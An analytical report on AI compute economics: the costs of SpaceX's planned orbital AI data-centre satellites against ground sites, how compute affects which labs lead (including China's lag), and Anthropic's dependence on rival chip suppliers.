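SpaceX's plan depends on reusing both parts of its Starship rocket cheaply. The booster lifts the rocket through the lower atmosphere and returns. The upper stage carries the satellites to orbit and has to survive a much faster and hotter descent. In November 2026 SpaceX recovered an upper stage for the first time but lost the booster on the same flight.

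SpaceX had already caught boosters, so it has now recovered both parts of the rocket, but not from the same flight. It still has to show that it can refly an upper stage soon after landing and without expensive repairs, which is where much of the saving would come from. A rocket that needs months of work between flights would be cheaper than one used only once, but probably not cheap enough to reach $200 per kilogram.

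Musk has said the first AI1 launch could come as early as the third quarter of 2027, while Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has said late 2027. Both dates are later than early 2027, when SpaceX had planned to launch two prototypes. SpaceX may have delayed the prototypes, or the later dates may refer to the finished design with Nvidia's computer. Either way, a lab is unlikely to be able to rent a useful amount of capacity in orbit before 2028.

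### How many satellites and how many flights

At AI1's average load of 120 kW, SpaceX would need 2,500 satellites to match the 300 MW of Colossus 1. It would need about 16,700 to supply 2 GW, the expected demand of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas.

At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, a satellite with the peak load of 150 kilowatts would weigh about 2.14 tonnes. The launch forecast by Google's Project Suncatcher team implies a payload of about 200 tonnes per Starship flight. The table also shows a more cautious 100 tonnes.

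| Average computing load | Satellites | Total weight | Flights at 100 tonnes | Flights at 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 2,500 | 5,400 tonnes | 54 | 27 |
| 2 GW | 16,700 | 36,000 tonnes | 357 | 179 |
| 120 GW, the whole licence | 1,000,000 | 2.1 million tonnes | 21,400 | 10,700 |

Matching Colossus 1 in orbit would therefore take about one flight a week for a year, with each flight carrying 100 tonnes. That is ambitious but not absurd for SpaceX, which already launches more often than anyone else. At its mid-2026 launch rate, SpaceX would need more than two years to lift the same mass, even if it carried nothing for Starlink or paying customers.

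If the satellites last five years, SpaceX would have to replace a fifth of the full constellation every year, indefinitely. That would take about 12 Starship launches a day at 100 tonnes a flight, or six at 200 tonnes.

These numbers are minimums, because folded satellites may fill Starship's cargo bay before they reach its weight limit, and AI1 could turn out heavier than planned. One Starlink model produces about 49 kilowatts of solar power per tonne. AI1 would have to produce over 40% more per tonne while also carrying a large radiator and a half-tonne computer.

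### What orbit costs

A simple formula gives the yearly cost of supplying one kilowatt of computing in orbit:

cost = (launch price per kg × kg per kW + satellite cost per kW) ÷ years of life

The satellite cost here covers everything except the computer, including the solar panels, radiator and lasers, since a lab has to buy chips whether the data centre is on the ground or in orbit. The weight includes the computer, because SpaceX has to launch it. Owners of ground data centres usually quote prices for the maximum load, so the comparison uses AI1's peak of 150 kilowatts, which gives a weight of 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt. It uses a satellite life of five years.

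The cost of building AI1 is the least certain input, so the table uses two assumed values, $5,000 per kilowatt ($750,000 per satellite) and $20,000 per kilowatt ($3 million per satellite). The launch prices per kilogram are the three that Google's team used: $1,800 today, the hoped-for $200, and $60, which could be SpaceX's own cost with Starship. For example, at today's launch price with the cheaper satellite, the cost is (1,800 × 14.3 + 5,000) ÷ 5, or about $6,100.

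| Launch price per kg | Yearly cost per kW, satellite at $5,000 per kW | Yearly cost per kW, satellite at $20,000 per kW |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | $6,100 | $9,100 |
| $200 | $1,600 | $4,600 |
| $60 | $1,200 | $4,200 |

22V Research's estimate for a building on the ground with a power supply comes to about $2,000 per kilowatt per year. Adding the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for electricity gives a total of about $2,600 to $5,000. If 22V's figure already includes some of the electricity, the ground is even cheaper.

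At today's launch price, a data centre in orbit costs more than even the most expensive ground site in this range. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to build the AI1 satellite, without its computer, for less than about $1.5 million to beat the cheapest ground sites, and for less than $3.3 million to beat the most expensive.

The launch price matters most while it is high. Cutting it from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram saves about $4,600 per kilowatt per year, while cutting it again to $60 saves only $400. Once launches cost $200 per kilogram, the price of the satellite matters most, and the two assumed satellite prices lead to yearly costs that differ by $3,000 per kilowatt. A satellite's life is nearly as important. If the cheaper satellite lasted three years instead of five, its yearly cost at the $200 launch price would rise from $1,600 to $2,600 per kilowatt, and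 it would lose its advantage over the cheapest ground sites.

The satellite's weight affects the cost as much as the launch price does, because the formula multiplies the two. Doubling AI1's weight adds about $570 a year when launches cost $200 per kilogram, but more than $5,000 at today's price. SpaceX could therefore accept a heavier satellite only if Starship becomes cheap.

The formula leaves out interest, insurance, failed launches and ground stations, all of which would add to the cost of orbit. The figure for the building on the ground is a rent, so it already includes the owner's financing and profit. But SpaceX launches its own satellites at cost, so it would pay less than the $1,800 it charges customers.

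### How much orbit could save

Chips and servers make up most of the cost of compute. 22V Research puts long-term contracts for a complete service at about $16,000 per kilowatt per year. If electricity is cheap, the building, power and cooling account for about $2,600 of this, or 16%. Moving a data centre to orbit could therefore save at most 16%, even if the satellites and launches were free.

A realistic saving is much smaller. With launches at $200 per kilogram and the cheaper satellite, orbit saves about $1,000 of the $16,000, or 6%. Where electricity costs $3,000 a year, the complete service would cost about $18,400 and orbit would save about 19%. Orbit therefore makes most sense for a company that can't get a site with cheap power.

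Failed chips could cancel the smaller saving, the $1,000 a year that orbit saves where power is cheap. If 3% to 6% of the GPUs fail each year and nobody can repair them, a satellite loses 7% to 14% of its potential computing over five years. At $16,000 per kilowatt, that lost capacity is worth roughly $1,100 to $2,200 a year. Orbit's real disadvantage may be smaller, because AI1's computer has no cables to come loose and a ground operator also has to pay for repairs. Still, the failure rate gets far less attention than the launch price and deserves as much.

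A lab might pay more to get compute sooner. With the cheaper satellite at today's launch price, orbit would add about $3,600 per kilowatt, or 22%, to the yearly bill. Anthropic paid a much larger premium at Colossus 1 to get chips that were already running. The case for orbit is therefore strongest if satellites let a lab avoid a wait of several years for power. But the lab would still have to wait for chips and memory, and the satellites are not yet available.

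### Published estimates and who made them

Musk is the most optimistic. In a memo quoted in Agentic Phenomenology's *Orbital Computation* (2026), he estimated that within two to three years "the lowest cost way to generate AI compute will be in space". He controls SpaceX, which would build, launch and rent out the satellites, and which used the idea to help sell shares. SpaceX also says that orbit will reduce operating and maintenance costs, as Space Coast Daily reported in February. A satellite needs no cooling water or technicians, but nobody can repair its chips.

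In *Orbital Data Centers*, a newsletter article about SpaceX's share sale, Struhsaker argues that AI satellites are not financially feasible unless launches cost less than $200 per kilogram. Google's team used the same threshold, though its comparison left out the cost of the satellite. In the formula above, orbit breaks even with the cheapest ground sites at $200 per kilogram if the satellite costs about $10,000 per kilowatt, and at about $550 if it costs half that. So $200 is a reasonable target for Starship, but the threshold depends on the cost of the satellite. Google has interests on several sides, because it owns SpaceX shares, designs chips for orbit and is one of the largest builders of data centres on the ground.

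SemiAnalysis, which sells its cost model to the industry, put the total cost of orbital computing in mid-2026 at several times the cost on the ground. That is much higher than the 22% to 41% premium that the formula gives at today's launch price, probably in large part because the formula uses SpaceX's own figure for the weight of AI1, which nobody outside the company can check until it flies one. If the satellite weighed four times as much, launching it would cost about $20,600 per kilowatt per year. Even at the lower price for building the satellite, the total including chips would then be about $35,000, more than twice the $16,000 on the ground.

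Becker is the most pessimistic. He called the plan for a million satellites "a fantasy" and told the Associated Press that it is "not going to happen". He had already criticised the technology industry's ambitions in space in a book. His argument about heat is weaker than his argument about scale. AI1's radiator looks large enough on paper, and Becker accepts that many smaller satellites could carry the necessary material at great expense. The plan for a million satellites is much harder to defend, because replacing them would take half a dozen or a dozen Starship launches every day.

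A few thousand satellites would be enough to test the economics, and SpaceX could launch them without using the bands above 600 kilometres if the two lower bands have room. Musk's two-to-three-year period ends between early 2028 and early 2029. If AI1 launches on his schedule, at most about 18 months of that period will remain after the first launch.

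## How far computing capacity decides which lab leads

Compute largely determines which companies can compete at the frontier, but it is a poor guide to which of them leads. AI labs are therefore only partly right to expect better models from more compute, but that expectation is why they pay extra for chips that are already running and have started to consider data centres in orbit.

### The labs' compute and their models

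Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates of how much compute each lab uses. Labs use different chips, so Epoch converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing how many simple (8-bit) operations each chip can perform per second. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, as about 2.3 H100s. The estimates include chips that a lab rents and exclude chips that its parent company rents to others.

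| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Models in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | About level with the best |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | About level with the best |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | About level with the best |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Behind |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Behind |

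The last column uses an early 2026 ranking of the labs by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The three labs with the most compute also had the three best sets of models. With only five labs, this match would occur by chance one time in ten if compute made no difference. Good models also attract the customers and investors who pay for more chips, so model quality affects compute as well as the reverse.

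Within each group, compute explains little about which lab leads. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI, yet FutureSearch thought Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus was probably the best model overall. Meta may have had nearly as much as Anthropic, but FutureSearch called Meta's Llama 4 "a bust".

The ranges are wide because labs disclose little. OpenAI has published its total power capacity, and xAI's data centres are well documented. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to the frontier lab. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) bases its figure for Anthropic mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW.

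OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but spending figures suggest that the memo's estimate was, if anything, too high. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Its capacity could still be larger than that spending implies, because it may have added most of it late in the year and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which probably cost less than Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that two Amazon sites alone gave Anthropic the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, so a total of over a million is plausible.

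The compute gap between Anthropic and OpenAI probably narrowed in 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter, while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for the whole of 2026. This comparison makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than it was over the full year, because its figure comes from late in a year of rapid growth.

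Anthropic still had a model at or near the top at the end of the year. Its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. On that index, its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the set-up available to the public, so the three-point difference doesn't show which model is better.

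### Larger runs, more experiments and more customers

A lab with more compute than its rivals can train a larger model, test more research ideas or serve more customers. Serving customers funds everything else, but a lab that is short of compute may have to turn away paying users even if its model is excellent, as Anthropic did in spring 2026.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. The two labs may therefore have been closer in research compute than in total compute. Half of OpenAI's December fleet is about 870,000 H100 equivalents, which Anthropic could have matched by using 73% of its own fleet for research.

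The final training run takes only a small part of the R&D share, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves a fifth of that, which is an assumption, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so

10²⁶ operations ÷ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

All of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have done that in two and a half days, less than 1% of a year. In practice a lab would use fewer chips for longer, but the total computation would be the same. The largest run in public estimates, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, would have taken all of OpenAI's chips only about 16 days.

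The value of the compute that goes to experiments is harder to measure. Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI agents. If a lab doubles only its R&D compute, it makes progress about 37% faster. To go twice as fast, it has to double both compute and labour, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and the chips are only useful if there are ideas worth testing. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the article's main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

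METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI doing research work. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half when the calculation includes the extra compute a company would buy for its more productive researchers. Anthropic withheld some of the data behind METR's estimate, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

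Many useful ideas need little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. Having more compute for experiments is therefore likely to matter more over time, though a small lab can still find something valuable.

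### Kaplan's account

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 study of scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single training run. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

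The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favour whatever scored well. The figure covers only "most" models, and a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, points out that Anthropic's largest models could therefore have used more compute.

Anthropic's training runs seem small beside its rivals'. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch's database, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest estimate, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The seven largest runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic has none of these runs, yet its models were ahead of xAI's and Meta's. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, so the list may be missing some large runs.

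Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The claim is flattering to a lab with less compute than OpenAI, but the low operation counts partly support it.

The scaling laws predict a model's loss, but Kaplan's other figures show that loss alone doesn't determine how well a model performs. Three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had almost the same loss after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning, which also takes compute, accounts for much of the difference.

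Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, without a matching acceleration in capability scores. Researchers disagree about the reason for this mismatch.

### How algorithms and compute work together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next. Because models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, Ho and colleagues used overlapping results to place models and benchmarks on one scale, then estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same level.

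Other estimates vary widely. An earlier paper by Ho and others, covering 2012 to 2023, found that pretraining efficiency grew threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, found a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly gain. MIRI included later training stages and measured how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less compute, which is easier than being first. A reader commented that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The reader argued that Meta and xAI had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a huge improvement.

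Better algorithms can partly compensate for a lack of hardware. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, which is the middle estimate, the effective compute behind the best models grows about 26-fold a year. Efficiency contributes more of that growth than compute does, at 2.6 doublings a year compared with 2.1. Its share would be larger at a lab that kept its training runs small, as Anthropic seems to have done.

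In October 2026, Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, Decrypt reported. Better methods let a lab do more with the same chips, but even an efficient lab can do more with additional chips.

Algorithmic progress is also hard to separate from computing capacity. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. The gain would count as algorithmic progress, but a lab with few chips would struggle to discover the design and would not benefit much from it.

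Kaplan's two statements are consistent because Anthropic needs a small part of its compute for any one training run and a great deal for the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that make the run efficient. Buying more chips helps a lab most if it has enough good ideas to test on them.

### SpaceX: chips without the best models

SpaceX is the clearest example of a company with more chips than it could turn into an advantage. Its Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre in the world, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in November 2026. That site had nearly as much compute as Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Yet FutureSearch had called xAI's Grok 4 and 4.1 "underwhelming", and SpaceX rented much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models were better.

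xAI did benefit from its early spending on chips. It began years after OpenAI and trained models good enough for analysts to compare with the leaders', which few other new companies have managed. If the comment on Grok 3 is right, xAI used compute to make up for weaker methods. That works for a while but gets expensive. In Tadepalli's model, a lab with four times the compute and the same researchers makes progress only 1.9 times as fast.

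The case is limited evidence. SpaceX had spare chips partly because Grok had fewer users than Claude or ChatGPT, which doesn't show that it lacked research ideas. It also kept much of Colossus 2 to train new models. If one of those models overtakes Anthropic's and OpenAI's, xAI's earlier results will look more like the usual delay between buying chips and learning to use them.

### China: less compute, but only months behind

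Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones, but their models are only months behind. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates that American labs have roughly seven times as much compute and a lead of six to nine months.

Epoch's study of one Chinese site illustrates the difference in hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. From the count they estimated how much heat the buildings could remove, and so how much computing equipment they could hold. The four buildings suitable for AI have room for 286 MW, and three were running. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye estimated the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of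 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, but comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between labs because Chinese companies have other data centres and also rent chips abroad. They owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported that the South China Morning Post put their rented foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

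It is tempting to conclude from the short lag that compute matters little. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. If the leader has R times as much compute, and the follower has access to the same methods, the time it takes the follower to reach the leader's present level is

years = log R ÷ log (g × c)

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency and c is the yearly growth in the follower's own training compute. For R = 7:

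| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag if the follower's compute stays the same | Lag if it grows 4.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 21 months | 9 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months | 7 months |
| 16-fold | 8 months | 6 months |

If efficiency improves sixfold and compute keeps growing, a lab with a seventh of the leader's chips would be about seven months behind. That is within Wang's range, so the short lag is roughly what a sevenfold disadvantage should produce. The calculation assumes that both labs put the same share of their compute into training runs and that methods spread immediately. The trailing lab can shorten the lag by concentrating its chips on one model, and the leader can lengthen it by keeping its methods secret.

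There are competing explanations for how Chinese labs have kept up. Parekh credits three American resources: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done much of the trial and error. It also fits the pattern of Chinese labs following closely without leading, since a lab can copy only what another has already built. Another explanation is Chinese labs' own research; DeepSeek-V3, for example, was one of the two sources for Barnett's list of innovations.

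Export controls explain China's gap in compute better than they explain its small gap in models. They limit which Nvidia chips China can buy and how well Huawei can make its own. Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Without the controls, Chinese labs would have more chips and would probably lag by less.

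In November 2026, Washington and the American labs moved to block chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Parekh estimates that American labs lead Chinese labs by three to six months, and he expects the lead to grow to nine. If it does, American chips and model answers probably helped Chinese labs keep up. But because the restrictions came together, it will be hard to tell which of the two helped more. If the lead stays the same through 2027, Chinese labs' own research will look like the better explanation for how they kept up, unless they found ways around the restrictions.

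The lead may be longer than a comparison of public models would indicate. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's index. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose by 9.5 points between June and September, so 6.9 points is a little over two months of progress at that pace. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, but nobody has published comparable scores for them.

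### Could a smaller lab rent its way to the frontier?

Reflection AI, which rents Nvidia GB300 chips from SpaceX, will help test whether a new lab can catch up using rented compute. FutureSearch estimates Reflection's dedicated capacity at 0.08 to 0.12 GW, based on two large contracts. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is 26,000 to 39,000 GB300s. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, Reflection has the equivalent of 65,000 to 97,000 H100s, about the same as Huawei's Horinger site and 4% to 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

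Reflection has enough compute for one serious attempt. Under the same assumptions as before, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 30 to 45 days using all its chips. Anthropic has advanced the frontier with less compute than that. But during the run, Reflection would have no chips left for experiments or customers, and it would need to get the method right without the many trials that Anthropic can run.

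Reflection's smaller fleet would hurt it most in research. In Tadepalli's model, a lab with a twentieth of a rival's R&D compute and equally productive researchers would progress about a quarter as fast. Reflection could make up some of the difference by using published methods, so it might match last year's best models without much compute. To overtake the leaders, it would need ideas they lack or a great deal more compute. It could try to rent more, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five largest labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

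A series of releases would be the most useful evidence. If Reflection's models came closer to the best ones with each release on independent tests, and the company published the compute used for each, outsiders could work out whether rented chips were enough, provided they also knew whether it had trained on other labs' outputs. A single strong model would prove less, because a lab can produce one by putting all its chips into one run and then be unable to afford the next.

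## Dependence on rivals and the pressure on safety decisions

Anthropic and Reflection AI rent chips from SpaceX, which is training models to compete with theirs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell compute to labs while building models of their own. Such a supplier earns more when its customer grows, but it may also lose users to that customer, which gives it a reason to want the customer to fail.

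### How a supplier can put pressure on a lab

SpaceX's bargaining power comes mainly from its right to cancel. Once the non-cancellable periods end in early 2027, it can threaten to give Anthropic 90 days' notice unless Anthropic agrees to a higher fee, and it can repeat the threat whenever compute gets scarcer. Anthropic can also threaten to cancel, and will be in the stronger position if compute rents fall.

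Anthropic's contracts with the hyperscalers, by contrast, require minimum payments until 2033 or 2036. Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach, so it would have to keep paying even if the service were poor.

A supplier can also serve itself first. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini. Google already gives its own frontier training priority for capacity. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), says the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out part of the site. If power or spare parts ran short there, SpaceX would have to choose between training its own model and serving its tenants.

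Forlini reports that Anthropic expects its suppliers to gain insight into its business that could inform their competitive strategies. Even without reading a lab's data, a supplier can see from the size of an order how much growth the lab expects, and the power its chips draw can show when it is busy.

Shareholdings give suppliers less control than their size suggests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. Lending may give suppliers more influence. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic. Zinner reports that when the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other agreements. Google's promised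 financing also depends partly on conditions in Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties.

SpaceX may also have claimed a say over what Anthropic's models do. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX keeps the right to take back its chips if Anthropic's AI acts in ways that harm humanity. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the press release contained no such clause, and it is unclear whether the contract does. The condition would matter mainly during the non-cancellable periods, because afterwards SpaceX can leave without a reason. An outside company's power to cut off a dangerous model might be a useful safeguard, but Musk did not define harm or say who would judge it. If SpaceX decided, it would get its chips back by ruling against a competitor.

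### What holds suppliers back

Anthropic's best protection is that it buys from several companies and can use several kinds of chip. Its software assigns work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini quotes the company as saying this took "years of significant investment". A lab whose software ran only on Nvidia's chips would have fewer suppliers to choose from. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes says the spread of suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has, but distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits.

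SpaceX also depends on Anthropic's payments. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's yearly commitment at 63% of SpaceX's revenue, a far larger share than at any of the hyperscalers. SpaceX can leave more easily than Anthropic's other suppliers, but it would lose the largest share of its revenue by doing so. Google could do without Anthropic's money, but its contract runs until 2033.

A supplier's rivalry with another lab can also help a customer. Musk was suing OpenAI when SpaceX signed with Anthropic, and Axios suggested that hurting Sam Altman was part of the deal's appeal.

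Anthropic hopes to depend less on its competitors through Anthropic Direct, but the plan will take years to make much difference, and the company will still need chips from suppliers such as Google.

### If SpaceX gives notice in January 2027

If SpaceX gave notice in January, it would end only one of the two agreements Anthropic describes, and SpaceX would have to wait until March to give notice on the other. Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest exits at early April and the end of May. Those dates could be later, because Anthropic's filing gives only the months in which the non-cancellable periods end. If each period lasts until the end of its month, the first agreement would run until 1 May and the second until 29 June.

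Anthropic would then have three months to replace the first group of chips, about half the time it normally takes to buy tens of thousands. Musk has promised more than the contract seems to require. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he wrote "We won't leave them hanging" and offered a "reasonable off-ramp", but he did not say how long it would be.

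If the other suppliers keep to their schedules, their capacity in April and May 2027 would look like this:

| Source of capacity | Likely position in spring 2027 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Running: nearly 1 GW of new capacity, due by the end of 2026 |
| Google, October 2025 agreement | Running: over 1 GW, due in 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom, April 2026 agreement | Starting: the first of several gigawatts arrives during 2027 |
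| Microsoft | Partly running: the spending commitment began in November 2026, but some of the GPU capacity Microsoft rents is late |
| Anthropic Direct | Mostly not started |
| Suppliers that still need finance, sites or permits | Almost nothing: 98% of the conditional payments fall after September 2027 |

At the June price of about $30 million per megawatt per year, Anthropic's full October rent would pay for roughly 1.2 GW. The new capacity from Amazon and Google is larger than that, but Anthropic ordered it to meet growth. Most of it should be in use by the time SpaceX's chips are no longer available.

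Spending gives a rough idea of how much capacity Anthropic would lose without SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to pay its longer-term suppliers $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, or $3.8 billion a month, compared with $3.1 billion a month for SpaceX. SpaceX therefore accounts for 45% of the combined spending. But it charges nearly twice as much per megawatt, so its share of capacity would be closer to 30%. The loss would be greater if the longer-term payments, and the capacity they buy, are concentrated later in the year.

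Claude's paying customers might notice less than this suggests. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving them in the first half of 2026. Its total compute bill for those six months was 55% of revenue, or about $9.0 billion, so nearly three-quarters went to other uses, mainly research and training. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing is larger than the whole bill and probably includes other research costs. Anthropic could in principle give up 30% of its capacity and still serve every customer by cutting only research. But in spring 2026 it chose to ration users instead, so it would probably split the loss between customers and research.

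SpaceX is unlikely to give notice just to harm a competitor, because it would lose $3.1 billion a month until it found another tenant or a profitable use for the chips. It would have a better reason if it suddenly needed the chips for Grok, or if another lab offered more. SpaceX is more likely to demand a higher fee than to end the deal, and three months' notice is too short for Anthropic to build an alternative.

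### What competition authorities have found

The FTC staff's report of January 2025 remains the fullest official account of partnerships between cloud companies and labs. The study did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The staff warned that partnerships could make it harder for labs to change supplier, give cloud companies inside knowledge of the labs, and limit other developers' access to compute and skilled engineers.

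The UK's CMA has looked more narrowly at whether an investor has gained influence or control over a lab, and it has cleared Google's and Microsoft's partnerships. In September 2024 it also ended its inquiry into Amazon's stake because Anthropic's British business was too small for merger law to apply, a conclusion that would be much harder to reach today.

All these decisions predate SpaceX's rentals, and no authority appears to have ruled on the rentals since. Merger law fits them badly because SpaceX's hold over Anthropic comes from a contract that either side can end, not from shares or board seats. A regulator would probably have to show that SpaceX had abused a dominant position, which would be difficult while three larger cloud companies sell similar capacity. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is an ordinary merger, so authorities can review it in the usual way.

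According to Zinner, Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows that its agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit. Google's limit is just below 15%, the level at which the CMA may examine a shareholding under its merger guidance. Cape Fear Advisors counted eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but found only four that both sides name in their filings.

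The main change of 2026 came in April, when Microsoft gave up the last of its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology through negotiation rather than under an FTC order.

Renting to rivals has made the market more open in the short term. It added a fourth large seller of capacity, let Anthropic serve customers it would otherwise have turned away, and gave Reflection enough chips for a serious attempt at a frontier model. But the largest blocks of capacity went to Anthropic and Google, which were already at the frontier. The longer-term effect is less healthy, because AI companies come to depend more on a few companies that own the chips and also sell models. At the October rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX about $37 billion a year. By the IEA's estimate of building costs, a year's payments, before running costs, would cover 0.7 to 0.9 GW of new data centres, which SpaceX could use to train Grok.

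### Do commitments make it harder to slow down?

Large compute commitments could make it harder for a lab to hold back a model over safety concerns. The argument is that a lab that owes billions in fixed payments needs revenue, and it has to release new models to earn it.

Anthropic accepts that it needs revenue to make the payments. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it told investors in a passage Kahn quotes. As of June 2026, its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future payments, while Anthropic's own commitments for the year to September 2027 come to $70.7 billion.

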